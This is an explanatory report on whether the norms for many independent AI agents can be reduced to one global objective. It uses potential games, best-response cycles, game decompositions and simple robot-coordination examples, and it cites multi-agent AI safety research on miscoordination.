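# Can the norms for many independent AI agents be reduced to a single global objective?

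## What does it mean to reduce norms for many agents to one objective?

An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm, a robot, or a program that trades or writes code for someone. When several agents act at the same time without a central controller, the right action for one often depends on what the others are doing. Economists, engineers and moral philosophers have all asked whether the norms for such agents reduce to a single quantity that they should all maximise together. If so, a designer could simply give every agent the same function; otherwise, the designer must specify some of what makes an action right separately for each agent. The answer depends largely on what "reduce" means, and a small example can separate the possible meanings.

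### Two robots in a corridor

Suppose two delivery robots are moving towards each other down a hospital corridor. Each must keep to its own left or its own right, and both must commit at the same moment. Neither side is better than the other, but the robots pass safely only if both keep left or both keep right. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they meet head-on.

The philosopher David Lewis built his 1969 book *Convention* around games with this structure. In his central case, as *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it, two players each choose A or B, and each receives 1 if the choices match and 0 if they do not, as with two drivers who each pick a side of the road. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's game theory course uses the example of two drivers approaching each other in a country without traffic rules.

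A *joint action* is one action for every agent. The corridor has four: both left, both right, and the two mismatches. A *norm* is a standard that determines which actions are correct. It may be a set of permitted joint actions, here "both left" and "both right". Or it may be a *conditional target* for each agent, a rule that fixes what the agent should do given what the others do, here "keep the same side as the other robot". A *compliant joint action* is one in which every agent meets its conditional target. In the corridor, the compliant joint actions are exactly the permitted ones, but this need not hold in other cases. If one robot had to match the other's side while the other had to choose the opposite side, no joint action would comply.

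A *global objective* is one function, written W, that gives every joint action a number to be maximised. The obvious choice for the corridor is 1 for a safe pass and 0 for a collision:

| | Second robot keeps left | Second robot keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First robot keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| First robot keeps right | 0 | 1 |

To reduce the norm to W is to claim that whoever has W no longer needs the norm.

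Game theory adds payoffs, numbers that measure how well each joint action serves a particular agent. A *best response* is an action that gives an agent its highest payoff, given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint action in which every agent's action is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by switching alone. Unlike a conditional target, a best response is defined by an agent's payoffs rather than by what the agent ought to do. In the corridor, the two agree only if we give each robot W as its payoff.

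Reducing the norms to one objective makes the corridor a *common-payoff game*, in which all agents receive the same payoff from every joint action. According to *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games with Common Payoffs*, such games arise when agents belong to one team or organisation and take its payoff as their own. The paper also notes that the best joint strategy in such a game is always a Nash equilibrium. This is because if one agent could raise the shared payoff by changing its strategy alone, the joint strategy would not be the best.

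The converse fails, because a Nash equilibrium need not be the best joint outcome. Suppose each robot has a distance sensor on its left side only. If both keep right, each can sense the other and they pass at full speed, which is worth 2. If both keep left, each has the other on its blind side and they must pass slowly, which is worth 1. "Both left" is still a Nash equilibrium, because a robot that switches alone causes a collision.

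### Three tests for a reduction

One can place at least three requirements on W. The names below are this report's own and are not used in the wider literature.

W passes the *joint test* if the joint actions that maximise it are exactly the permitted ones. The test checks whether W correctly describes what is permitted, and an outside observer could apply it after the agents have acted.

W passes the *one-at-a-time test* if each agent, maximising W over its own action while the others' actions stay fixed, would do exactly what its conditional target requires. If aᵢ is agent i's action and a₋ᵢ is everyone else's actions, then for every i and every a₋ᵢ, the values of aᵢ that maximise W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) must be exactly the actions that i's target allows. Requiring this for every a₋ᵢ is demanding because it includes cases where the other agents misbehave.

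W passes the *guidance test* if each agent can work out its own correct action from W without seeing the others' choices.

In the corridor, W reaches its maximum of 1 only when both robots keep left or both keep right, so it passes the joint test. It also passes the one-at-a-time test, because each robot maximises W by matching the other. If the other robot keeps left, keeping left yields 1 and keeping right yields 0. If the other keeps right, these values swap.

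It fails the guidance test. Suppose a robot assigns probability p to the other keeping left. Keeping left has an expected W of p, and keeping right has an expected W of 1 − p. The robot should keep left if p is above one half, but W doesn't determine p. Two robots with the same correct objective and flawless reasoning can therefore still collide. If each tosses a fair coin, they collide half the time. That pair of coin tosses is a Nash equilibrium once we allow random choices, because neither robot can improve the odds by changing only its own behaviour.

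The robots have no way to choose between two equally good maxima. They could use a *convention*, which is one of several equally workable patterns that each agent follows because it expects the others to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives driving on the right in the United States as an example, and contrasts it with eating and sleeping, which everybody does, but not by convention. "Keep right" would get the robots past each other every time, but it is an extra fact about the hospital that they can't derive from W.

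The robots with one-sided sensors show another way the tests can give different results. For them, W is 2 for "both right" and 1 for "both left". If the norm still permits either matching pair, this W fails the joint test because "both left" is permitted but doesn't maximise W. It passes the one-at-a-time test because matching the other robot is still the best either can do alone.

### Why a single round is too easy

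For agents who act once, some W passes the joint test for almost any norm, even though the test seems to be the natural meaning of "reduction". Suppose a norm consists of a set of permitted joint actions, and let W be 1 on every joint action in the set and 0 on every other. If the norm permits at least one joint action, the maximisers of W are exactly the permitted joint actions. If it permits none, the construction fails, because W is 0 everywhere and every joint action maximises it.

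This works for sensible norms, absurd ones, and even norms meant to stop agents from thinking about overall results, so we learn almost nothing from it. To write the function down, we must already know which joint actions the norm permits, and the function only restates that list as numbers. A reduction becomes interesting when W has to do more than restate the norm.

W may also be required to reproduce each agent's duty, and the 1-or-0 function can fail this requirement. Suppose the robots can stop as well as go left or right. A robot should still match a moving partner, but if its partner has stopped, it should pass on its own right to leave the other side free for hospital beds. The compliant joint actions are still "both left" and "both right", since the rule never tells a robot to stop, so the 1-or-0 function still passes the joint test. But once one robot has stopped, W is 0 whatever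 the other does. Left, right and stopping therefore all maximize W, which fails to reproduce the other robot's duty to keep right.

This case can be repaired by setting W to one half whenever one robot stops and the other keeps right. A robot facing a stopped partner then does best by keeping right, and a robot facing a moving partner still does best by matching it, since a match is worth 1. The two permitted joint actions remain the only global maxima of W. Whether a repair exists for every set of conditional targets is a harder question. It depends on what game theorists call potential functions, which are single functions that track every agent's incentive to change its own action.

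Other requirements for W raise their own difficulties. A designer may want each agent to be able to apply W using only what that agent can observe. The designer may also want to express norms that concern a whole series of meetings, such as "take turns giving way", as scores that add up across meetings. If the agents work for different people, W may have to represent all of those people's values.

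### Norms as a problem for AI research

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, posed a close relative of this question as an open research problem. They started from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard basis for treating a single rational agent as one that maximises the expected value of a function. They then asked whether an analogous theory could exist for a group of cooperating agents that serve one goal. Such a theory, they argued, would have to represent two things besides values and beliefs. One was communication. The other was norms, which they defined as "constraints or objective functions for the policies of individual agents" that keep the group as a whole working, as opposed to getting the most out of each member acting alone. (A policy is a rule that takes an agent from what it observes to what it does.)

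Under the definition, a norm applies to the individual, but its purpose concerns the group. The three tests check how far the norm and its purpose can diverge. They diverge widely in an example from Critch and Krueger, in which a person declines to do something because it would be bad if everyone did it, although it might do slight good if only one person did. Let W measure the good of all. If everyone else refrains, maximising W over one's own action then means doing what the norm rules out, so this W fails the one-at-a-time test. A better W might mark the act down, but it would no longer measure only the good that the act does, and somebody would have to explain where the extra term came from.

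Critch and Krueger also warned against treating a fleet of AI systems as one big agent when the systems are "operationally separated", meaning that each has fast connections within itself and only slow ones to the others. Describing the fleet as a single agent hides the work of dividing up responsibilities and balancing each unit's autonomy against the functioning of the whole. They likewise held that instructing many units to serve one person does not reduce to instructing each unit to serve that person, because the units may get in one another's way. For example, the two robots in the corridor are still stuck if each has been told to "serve the hospital". One remedy they proposed was a separate coordinating unit that only communicates with the rest.

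Later the same year, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) surveyed what can replace a coordinator when no trusted central authority makes and enforces decisions. Its answer relied on norms, in two distinct senses. In some of the work it describes, norms are constraints that designers impose before the agents meet, so that individual behaviours fit together and the agents have less to negotiate. In other work, norms are equilibria, stable points that a population can settle into.

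"All robots keep right" is a norm of the first kind. It gives perfect guidance, at the price of forbidding "both left", which was never wrong. The equilibrium reading keeps both patterns but sets a low bar for correctness, because a population of robots with one-sided sensors can settle just as firmly on the slow pattern, "both left", as on the fast one. (Dafoe and colleagues themselves use "convention" where interests coincide and "norm" where rewards and sanctions hold a pattern in place. Here "norm" covers both.)

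### Agents built by different parties

A hospital that owns both robots can solve the problem by programming them to keep right, but it can't program a courier firm's robot that enters the building. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the person or organisation an agent acts for its *principal*, and uses *miscoordination* for cases in which agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal.

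They tested a version of the corridor with language models. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving practice, in which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian practice, in which they pull over to the left. GPT-4 Vision described each traffic scene to both copies, and each copy then chose an action. The fine-tuned pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 for base models.

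The models are several generations old and the researchers deliberately trained them to clash, so the figure is weak evidence of how often deployed agents would collide. How the pair failed is more informative. Both models had the same aim, and each behaved correctly according to its own training, but each had learned a fixed action, "pull right" or "pull left", when the situation required a conditional target.

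Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with identical preferences can coordinate easily if they can communicate. One announces what it will do and the others act accordingly, since the first has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to deviate. Hammond and colleagues expect problems to remain where there is no time to communicate, or where communicating would take too many resources or breach someone's privacy.

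Testing each agent alone will not find the problem, because each fine-tuned driver would have passed a driving test in its own country. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that evaluations of single agents cannot predict the hazards that arise from interaction, including agents working at cross-purposes.

All of this assumes the principals want the same thing. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" coordination, in which an AI system answers to one clear principal, from "horizontal" coordination, in which several principals have preferences that count. The courier firm and the hospital may each want their own robot to go first. Someone has to decide how much weight W gives each owner's wishes before anyone can check whether W reproduces the norms for the two robots, and the owners may disagree about those weights too.

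## When can one function reproduce what each agent should do given the others?

The 1-or-0 function for the corridor needed a repair before it reproduced a robot's duty towards a stopped partner. For some sets of conditional targets, no such repair exists. The theory of potential games, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley founded in 1996, provides tools for identifying which sets a single function can reproduce. Monderer and Shapley asked when a single function can replace the separate payoffs of all the agents.

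### Exact potentials

Let uᵢ be agent i's payoff. An *exact potential* is a function W on joint actions with the following property. Whenever one agent changes its action and the others stay put, W changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff:

W(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), for every i, aᵢ, aᵢ′ and a₋ᵢ.

*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) describes the games that have such a W as those equivalent to a common-payoff game. In these games, each agent's payoff is a shared payoff plus a term that depends only on what the others do. The agent cannot affect that term, so dropping it does not change its choices.

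One can test for an exact potential without guessing W. Choose any two agents and two actions for each, and hold everyone else fixed. The first agent switches actions, then the second switches, then the first switches back, then the second switches back. The test adds up each agent's gains from its own switches. If W exists, this total is the change in W over a round trip, which is zero. Monderer and Shapley showed that if the total is zero around every such four-step cycle, an exact potential exists. In the corridor, with a payoff of 1 for a safe pass, the four gains starting from "both left" are −1, +1, −1 and +1, which sum to zero, so an exact potential exists.

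An exact potential may not be worth maximising. Suppose two couriers can each share a map or withhold it. Withholding raises a courier's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2, whatever the other does. This game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and the number of couriers who withhold is an exact potential for it. That number is highest when both withhold, which leaves both worse off than if both had shared.

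### Which action is correct, and by how much

A conditional target usually fixes which action is correct without fixing how much worse the alternatives are. Exact potentials are therefore too strict a standard for norms. Suppose the first robot must always keep left and the second must match it, and give each robot 1 for meeting its target and 0 otherwise. Starting from "both left", the first robot loses 1 by switching to the right. The second gains 1 by following, the first gains 1 by returning, and the second gains 1 by returning too. The total is 2, so no exact potential exists. Yet a suitable W is easy to write down:

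| | Second robot keeps left | Second robot keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First robot keeps left | 3 | 2 |
| First robot keeps right | 0 | 1 |

In each column the top number is larger, so the first robot always keeps left. In each row the larger number is on the matching side, so the second robot matches the first. The exact test failed only because of the sizes of the payoffs, which were arbitrary.

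Game theorists have several weaker kinds of potential that ignore some or all of this information:

| Kind of potential | What W must track when one agent changes its action |
|---|---|
| Exact | The size of the change in the agent's payoff |
| Ordinal | Whether the payoff rises, falls or stays the same |
| Generalised ordinal | Rises only: if the payoff rises, W rises |
| Best-response | Which actions are best for the agent, given the others |

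Voorneveld (2000) introduced the last kind in *Best-response potential games*. His definition, which *Best-response dynamics in directed network games* (2021) also uses, requires a single function W such that, for every agent i and every a₋ᵢ, the actions that maximise W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) are exactly those that maximise i's payoff, uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ). Replacing "the actions that maximise i's payoff" with "the actions that i's target allows" gives the one-at-a-time test.

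With finitely many agents and actions, such a W, called a best-response potential, exists exactly when the game has no *best-response cycle*. A best-response cycle is a chain of joint actions that returns to its start, where at each step one agent switches to a best response and at least one switch is a strict improvement. Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, stresses that only one step has to be an improvement and the rest may be moves between equally good replies.

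Suppose W exists. Switching to a best response never lowers W, and it raises W if the old action was not a best response. Going once round a cycle would therefore raise W, which is impossible because the cycle ends at the joint action where it started.

If there is no cycle, we can define W at each joint action as minus the greatest number of strict improvements in any chain of best responses starting there. This number is finite, because a chain that repeated a strict improvement would contain a cycle. An agent can always switch back and forth between two best responses, so both have the same W. After a strict improvement, the greatest number of improvements still possible is at least one lower, so W rises. So, given what the others do, an agent's best responses all have the same W, and its other actions have a lower W. Milchtaich uses nearly the same construction for chains in which every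 step is an improvement.

One cycle is therefore enough to rule out W. *The Price of Universal Temporal Reachability* (2026) analyses agents that buy time-stamped links in a network to reach one another. One agent drops a link, a second buys one, a third drops one, and after six such best responses the network is back where it began, so this game has no potential.

### When a target leaves a choice

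The clause about equally good replies matters for norms that permit more than one action. Suppose the second robot must always keep the opposite side from the first. The first must match the second if the second keeps right, but may do as it likes if the second keeps left. Writing the first robot's side first, W would have to satisfy

W(left, left) < W(left, right) < W(right, right) < W(right, left) = W(left, left).

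The equality follows from the first robot's freedom to choose either side, and this equality makes the chain impossible. Robots that only correct violations would still stop at (right, left), where both comply, and a function with the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 along the chain would guide them there. But that function would rate keeping left as worse for the first robot, although the norm does not rank its two permitted actions.

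Kukushkin (2012), in *Cournot tatonnement and potentials*, calls Voorneveld's definition "over-exacting" for this kind of reason. For agents to settle, it's enough that W rises whenever one of them replaces a wrong action with a best response. He shows that every best-response potential has this weaker property, but that the converse can fail even in a finite game. The weaker property is enough if agents only have to avoid forbidden actions, but if W is supposed to replace the norm, it must also preserve the permissions, which requires the equality in Voorneveld's definition.

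### The sixteen smallest cases

If two agents can each keep left or keep right, and each has exactly one correct reply to each of the other's actions, then an agent's conditional target is one of four rules: always keep left, always keep right, match the other, or differ from the other. This gives 16 possible pairs of rules.

The four joint actions form the corners of a square, and each side of the square is a change of action by one agent. An arrow on each side points to the end that is correct under that agent's target. W must increase along every arrow. The 16 pairs of rules correspond to the 16 ways of directing the four arrows.

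A suitable W exists unless the arrows form a loop, with all of them running clockwise or all anticlockwise. So 14 of the 16 pairs have a single W. In the two exceptions, one agent must match the other, and the other must differ from it. If the first must match, the second leaves "both left" by switching to the right, the first follows, the second switches back to the left, and the first follows again, which returns them to "both left".

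Game theorists call this pattern matching pennies, after a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they don't. *The graph structure of two-player games* (2022) generalises the observation to two players with any number of actions. An ordinal potential exists if and only if every cycle of single-player changes that never leaves the mover worse off also never leaves the mover better off.

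The numbers of compliant joint actions in the 16 cases are as follows:

| | Second: always left | Second: always right | Second: match | Second: differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: always left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First: always right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First: match | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| First: differ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The two pairs without a W are also the two that no joint action can satisfy. With three actions, however, conditional targets can fail to reduce to one function even when some joint action satisfies them all.

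### The escort and the explorer

Suppose an explorer robot surveys two zones, N and S, and an escort robot protects it. Either robot can also be at the depot, D. The escort must be wherever the explorer is. If the escort is in one zone, the explorer must be in the other, so that the pair covers both. If the escort is at the depot, the explorer must return there.

Write W(escort, explorer). If both are in N, the explorer should be in S, so W(N, N) < W(N, S). The escort should then follow it to S, so W(N, S) < W(S, S). The explorer should now be in N, and the escort should follow it again. Altogether, W must satisfy

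W(N, N) < W(N, S) < W(S, S) < W(S, N) < W(N, N),

which is impossible. No function passes the one-at-a-time test for these targets. Yet the robots can comply with them perfectly well, because at (D, D) the escort is with the explorer and the explorer is at the depot, as it should be when the escort is there.

The 1-or-0 function still passes the joint test here, since (D, D) is the only compliant joint action, but it doesn't reproduce the escort's duty to follow the explorer into N. Any change that restored all four duties in N and S would bring back the impossible chain.

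The robots may also have trouble reaching (D, D). Once both are in N or S, no target sends either of them to the depot, and they chase each other indefinitely. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2022) note in *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* that such traps are easy to construct.

Agents in a cycle can sometimes still reach an equilibrium. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) defines a game as *weakly acyclic* if, from every joint action, some chain of best responses leads to an equilibrium. Milchtaich shows that these are the games with a *weak potential*, a function that increases along at least one available improvement from every joint action that is not an equilibrium. One such function is minus the number of steps to the nearest equilibrium.

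With a weak potential for norms, whenever some agent is not complying, at least one agent can make a required correction that raises the potential, but another agent's required correction may lower it. A designer could use such a potential by adding a rule about who corrects first. Milchtaich calls this a priority rule and proves that a game is weakly acyclic exactly when some priority rule removes all the cycles. No priority rule would help in the escort's case, because only one robot has anything to correct at each of the four joint actions in N and S.

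### Structures that guarantee a potential

Some kinds of interaction cannot produce cycles. The best known are *congestion games*, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. In these games, agents choose among shared resources, and the utility of using a resource depends only on how many agents use it. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Legacci and colleagues, 2025) notes that congestion games are equivalent to games with an exact potential.

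Suppose three robots choose between two lifts. At lift A, each robot waits 1 minute for every robot using the lift, so three users each wait 3 minutes. At lift B, each waits 2 minutes for every robot using it. The potential is minus the sum of the waits the robots would each face on joining if they joined their lifts one by one. With all three at lift A, the potential is −(1 + 2 + 3) = −6. If one moves to lift B, its wait falls from 3 minutes to 2, and the potential rises by the same amount, to −(1 + 2 + 2) = −5.

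The total wait falls by 3 minutes, from 9 to 6, because the move also shortens the wait for the two robots left behind. So when each robot minimises its own wait, the function they jointly maximise is not the hospital's total waiting time.

According to Kukushkin, a game has an exact potential if and only if each agent's payoff can be written as a sum of shared terms, where each term counts equally for every agent that takes part in it. W is the sum of all these terms, each counted once. When an agent changes its action, it affects only the terms it takes part in. Its payoff includes all of those terms, so its payoff and W change by the same amount.

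In one of his examples, each sender in a network has a fixed path and chooses how much to send. W is the sum of the senders' private rewards minus the link costs, with each link's cost counted once even though every sender using the link pays it.

Reciprocal interactions between pairs are a special case. Suppose each agent's payoff is a private term plus one term for each other agent, and the term for i's dealings with j equals the term for j's dealings with i. Then W is the sum of the private terms and the pair terms, again counting each pair once.

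Agents can have a potential even when their interests conflict. Hwang and Rey-Bellet discuss rival firms that sell into one market where the price falls as total output rises. Each firm's output hurts the others, but the firms have a potential because any two of them, i and j, inflict the same loss on each other, βsᵢsⱼ, where sᵢ and sⱼ are their outputs and β measures how fast the price falls.

One-way interactions are more likely to rule out a single function. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, give an example with three players in a ring and two actions, where each player does better by differing from the next. The players could be three robots, each trying to avoid the next robot's radio channel. Starting from (a, a, b), the first robot moves to b, then the third to a, the second to b, the first to a, the third to b and the second to a, which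 restores (a, a, b). Each move helps the robot that makes it, but no function can increase with every move and return to its starting value. If each robot instead had to avoid interference with both of the others, the number of pairs on different channels would be an exact potential.

These structures are sufficient but not necessary for passing the one-at-a-time test. W exists for the robot that always keeps left and the partner that must match it, even though only the partner responds to the other. Designers can also choose payoffs that create a potential.

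### Splitting a game into parts

A game may fail the exact test badly or only slightly. Candogan and colleagues made this precise by showing that every finite game splits uniquely into three parts. The *nonstrategic* part consists of payoffs an agent cannot affect. The *potential* part has an exact potential. The *harmonic* part contains the circular incentives.

The decomposition represents each joint action as a point and connects any two that differ in one agent's action. It labels each connection with the gain to the agent who switches, which removes the nonstrategic part. The potential part consists of the differences in a function W across the connections, with W chosen so that these differences fit the gains as closely as possible by least squares. The remainder is the harmonic part, in which the gains flowing into each joint action equal the gains flowing out.

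We can do this by hand for two agents with two actions each. If the first robot must always keep left and the second must match it, the gains around the square are −1, +1, +1 and +1, which total 2. Dividing that total evenly among the four steps gives a harmonic part of ½ per step. Subtracting it leaves −1½, +½, +½ and +½, which sum to zero and so have an exact potential.

In the table below, each pair of numbers gives the first robot's payoff and then the second's:

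| Joint action (first, second) | Original payoffs | Potential part | Harmonic part | Nonstrategic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 1, 1 | ¾, ¼ | −¼, ¼ | ½, ½ |
| left, right | 1, 0 | ¼, −¼ | ¼, −¼ | ½, ½ |
| right, left | 0, 0 | −¾, −¼ | ¼, −¼ | ½, ½ |
| right, right | 0, 1 | −¼, ¼ | −¼, ¼ | ½, ½ |

The harmonic part is a small game of matching pennies in which the first robot gains by differing and the second by matching. Reading down the table, the potential part has W values of 1½, 1, 0 and ½, which are half those of the W given earlier for the same norm. The circular incentives in the harmonic part are too weak to change which action is best for either robot.

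In the escort example they are not too weak. Each robot again gets 1 for meeting its target and 0 otherwise. The closest potential function is 1 at (D, D), ½ at all four joint actions in N and S, and 0 elsewhere. The compliant joint action, (D, D), still has the highest value. But the function is constant across the four joint actions in N and S, where the duties form a cycle, so it loses the escort's duty to follow the explorer from N to S.

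When no exact potential exists, the nearest one can still be useful. Candogan and colleagues show that if the payoffs in two games never differ by more than ε, no agent in one game can gain more than 2ε by switching away from a Nash equilibrium of the other. Maximising the nearest potential therefore leaves every agent with little to gain by switching if the harmonic part is small. In the table, the harmonic payoffs never exceed ¼, so the bound is ½, though neither robot actually gains anything by leaving "both left". For norms, the guarantee is meaningful only if the payoffs measure how serious each violation is.

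### How common are cycles?

Cycles soon become typical as agents or actions are added, even though 14 of the 16 cases with two agents and two actions each have none. This still assumes that each agent has exactly one correct reply to everything the others might do, and treats every possible set of correct replies as equally likely. For n agents with two actions each, the number of sets without a cycle is the number of ways to direct the edges of an n-dimensional cube without creating a cycle. For two agents with m actions each, the share of sets without a cycle is the sum over k from 1 to m of C(m, k)² · k! · (2mk − k²) / m²ᵏ⁺², where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k actions from m, and k is the number of compliant joint actions.

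| Agents | Actions each | Share of target sets with a single W |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 87.5% (14 of 16) |
| 2 | 3 | 76% (555 of 729) |
| 2 | 10 | 39% |
| 2 | 100 | 5% |
| 3 | 2 | 45% (1,862 of 4,096) |
| 4 | 2 | 4.5% |

Far more of these sets can be met. Bichler and colleagues cite a 2000 result by Yosef Rinott and Marco Scarsini that the chance of a random game having a Nash equilibrium without randomisation tends to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as the game grows. A compliant joint action is an equilibrium of this kind if each agent's target is its best response. So in large random cases, most sets of targets can be met but almost none reduce to a single W, and the escort and the explorer are typical of this.

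Heinrich and colleagues studied how often agents in random games settle when they take turns playing best responses. They drew each payoff independently from a continuous distribution, which makes every pattern of best responses equally likely. With two players and m actions each, the probability of reaching an equilibrium is about √(π/m) for large m, or about 18% for a hundred actions. This is higher than the 5% in the table because agents can still settle from some starting points in a game that has a cycle.

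With three or more players, whether play settles depends on the order in which they move. If they move in a fixed rotation, the share of games that settle tends to zero as the game grows. If a randomly chosen player moves at each step, the share tends to one among games that have an equilibrium.

A three-player example in the paper shows why. In a fixed rotation the players go round the same four joint actions forever, whereas a random order eventually gives a move to a player whose best response leads out. When a potential exists, the order hardly matters, since every improvement increases W and W cannot increase forever. (This assumes that agents move one at a time, since two who correct themselves at the same moment can overshoot.)

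Independent random payoffs are a poor model of carefully written rules. Traffic rules and lift queues have structure, often the kind that guarantees a potential. The figures are better evidence of what happens when many parties write rules for their own agents without consulting each other, though even those rules would rarely be as unrelated as random draws.

### What potentialness predicts about learning

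Bichler and colleagues turned the split into a single score, *potentialness*. It is the size of the potential part of a game's gains divided by the sum of the sizes of the potential and harmonic parts, where size means the square root of the sum of squares. The score is 1 for a game with an exact potential and 0 for a purely harmonic one. They report 1 for the prisoner's dilemma, 0 for matching pennies, and 0.36 for Lloyd Shapley's game, in which two players have three actions each and their best responses form a cycle.

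They generated a million random games for each of several game sizes, with two to ten agents and two to 24 actions per agent. As the games grew, the average score fell and the scores varied less. The dimension counts in Candogan and colleagues help explain the fall. Once the nonstrategic part is removed, the potential part accounts for three of the four remaining dimensions when two agents have two actions each, about half when two agents have 24 actions each, and about a fifth when ten agents have two actions each.

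Bichler and colleagues then simulated learning in which each agent began by choosing among its actions with equal probability and repeatedly shifted probability towards the actions that were doing best. All agents updated together, for up to 2,000 rounds. A run counted as successful if every agent came within a relative loss of 10⁻⁸ of its best response. Games with a score below 0.4 rarely converged, and games above 0.6 mostly did.

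The pattern arises partly because high-scoring games are more likely to have a strict equilibrium, in which every agent would lose by switching alone, and this learning method can only settle at such points. But the pattern persisted even among games with a strict equilibrium, so the score also helps predict whether agents will find one.

The same pattern appeared in auctions and contests, which the researchers chose because firms increasingly leave bidding and pricing to learning software. All-pay auctions, in which losers also pay their bids, had the lowest scores, and learning did not converge. First-price and second-price auctions scored higher, and learning converged. When bidders' valuations were private, however, even the all-pay auction could have a pure equilibrium that algorithms were able to learn. Potentialness therefore depends on the whole situation, including what the agents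 know, and not only on the bidding rules.

The score also takes a lot of computation, because the matrix used to calculate it grows exponentially with the number of agents. For a given number of agents and actions, though, the matrix only has to be built once.

Potentialness does not determine whether W exists, so it cannot replace checking for cycles. With payoffs of 1 and 0, the robots that must "always keep left" and "match" score about 0.63 and have a W, while the escort and the explorer score 0.5 and have none. But the score can be much higher even when no W exists. Suppose one robot must match and the other must differ, with 1 at stake for each, and both have a third option of driving into a wall for a loss of 100. They score about 0.99 because nearly all of the incentive is to avoid the wall, on which they agree. They still have no compliant joint action and no W that reproduces their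 duties.

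## If all agents share one objective, does each know what to do?

If a function W passes the one-at-a-time test, each agent can use it to find the right response to anything the others do. But an agent that must act before it sees the others doesn't know which actions to respond to. In the corridor, two robots that share W and each pick a side independently at random collide half the time. Robots that meet every day can learn from their last meeting, but whether this helps depends on how they correct themselves.

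### Correcting at the same moment

Suppose each robot remembers what the other did yesterday and plays its best response to that. On the first day, one robot keeps left, the other keeps right, and they collide. On the second day, each switches to the side the other used, so they collide again. On the third day they switch back, and the cycle repeats. W is 0 every day, although either robot could have ended the collisions by staying on its side while the other switched.

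Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, found that this is the usual outcome when two agents have many actions. They drew the value of W for each joint action independently from one continuous distribution, and had both players switch to their best responses at once in every round. If each player has enough actions, they proved, play falls into a cycle of two joint actions with probability at least 1 − ε, and does so within log ε / log(3/4) rounds. For ε = 0.05 that is about 10 rounds. (The proof in their appendix divides ε among three possible failures, which strictly gives about 14.)

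The cycle arises because simultaneous correction between two players creates two separate chains of replies. The first player's action today replies to the second player's action yesterday, which replied to the first player's action the day before. The remaining actions form the other chain. Within each chain the players take turns, so W rises with every change until the chain reaches a Nash equilibrium. If the chains reach different equilibria, then each day one player acts on one equilibrium and its partner on the other, and the next day they swap. In the corridor, one chain is stuck at "both left" and the other at "both right".

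In random games of this kind, the chains can stop at many places. If each player has m actions, a joint action is an equilibrium when its W is the highest among itself and the 2m − 2 others that one player could reach by changing only their own action. On average there are therefore m²/(2m − 1) equilibria, or about 25 when m is 50, and the two chains seldom end at the same one. They also stop quickly. After one reply, W is the highest of about m draws, and the chain continues only if one of the next player's roughly m new draws is higher, so it stops with a probability of about one half. If it continues, W is the highest of about 2m draws, and the probability of stopping rises to about two thirds.

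Games can end in a two-step cycle even when the players' payoffs are not identical. In simulations with 50 actions per player, at least 90% of games ended this way once the correlation between the players' payoffs reached 0.9. With 500 actions, a correlation of 0.75 was enough.

In simulations with three players, by contrast, play nearly always reached a Nash equilibrium when payoffs were highly correlated. This held with 50 actions per player, with 100, and with four players. With three or more players, each player replies to at least two others, so play no longer splits into independent chains. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues have no proof for this case, and they did not simulate more than four players.

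Extra agents do not guarantee an escape, however, because the objectives people write are rarely as patternless as random draws. Suppose four robots share an objective that counts the pairs on the same radio channel, and two start on channel 1 and two on channel 2. Each robot shares its channel with one other and would share with two if it switched and the others stayed put. All four therefore switch at once, which leaves two on each channel again, and they repeat this forever. If they took turns, one robot would switch, the robot it left behind would follow, and all four would stay on the same channel.

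Taking turns works whenever W exists, but someone has to arrange the turns. Randomness also works. If each corridor robot switches with probability ½ after a collision, there is an even chance that exactly one of them moves, and the average wait for a safe pass is two rounds. Both remedies need repeated meetings, so neither helps at the first meeting, and both need a rule that W does not contain.

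### A better equilibrium that best responses do not select

The robots with one-sided sensors seem to have an easier problem. They score 2 if both keep right, 1 if both keep left, and 0 if they mismatch. Game theorists call this game Hi-Lo. Almost everyone says that both should obviously keep right, but best-response reasoning does not lead to that answer.

Let p again be the probability that the other robot keeps left. Keeping left has an expected W of p, and keeping right has an expected W of 2(1 − p), so a robot should keep right if p is below two thirds. To estimate p, it has to predict what the other robot will do, but the other will keep right only if its own estimate of the probability that the first keeps left is also below two thirds. Further reasoning about each other's reasoning only repeats this condition. Because both keeping right is now the better outcome, the threshold has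 risen from one half to two thirds, and a robot needs less confidence that the other will keep right before doing so itself. But if each is sure that the other will keep left, both should still keep left.

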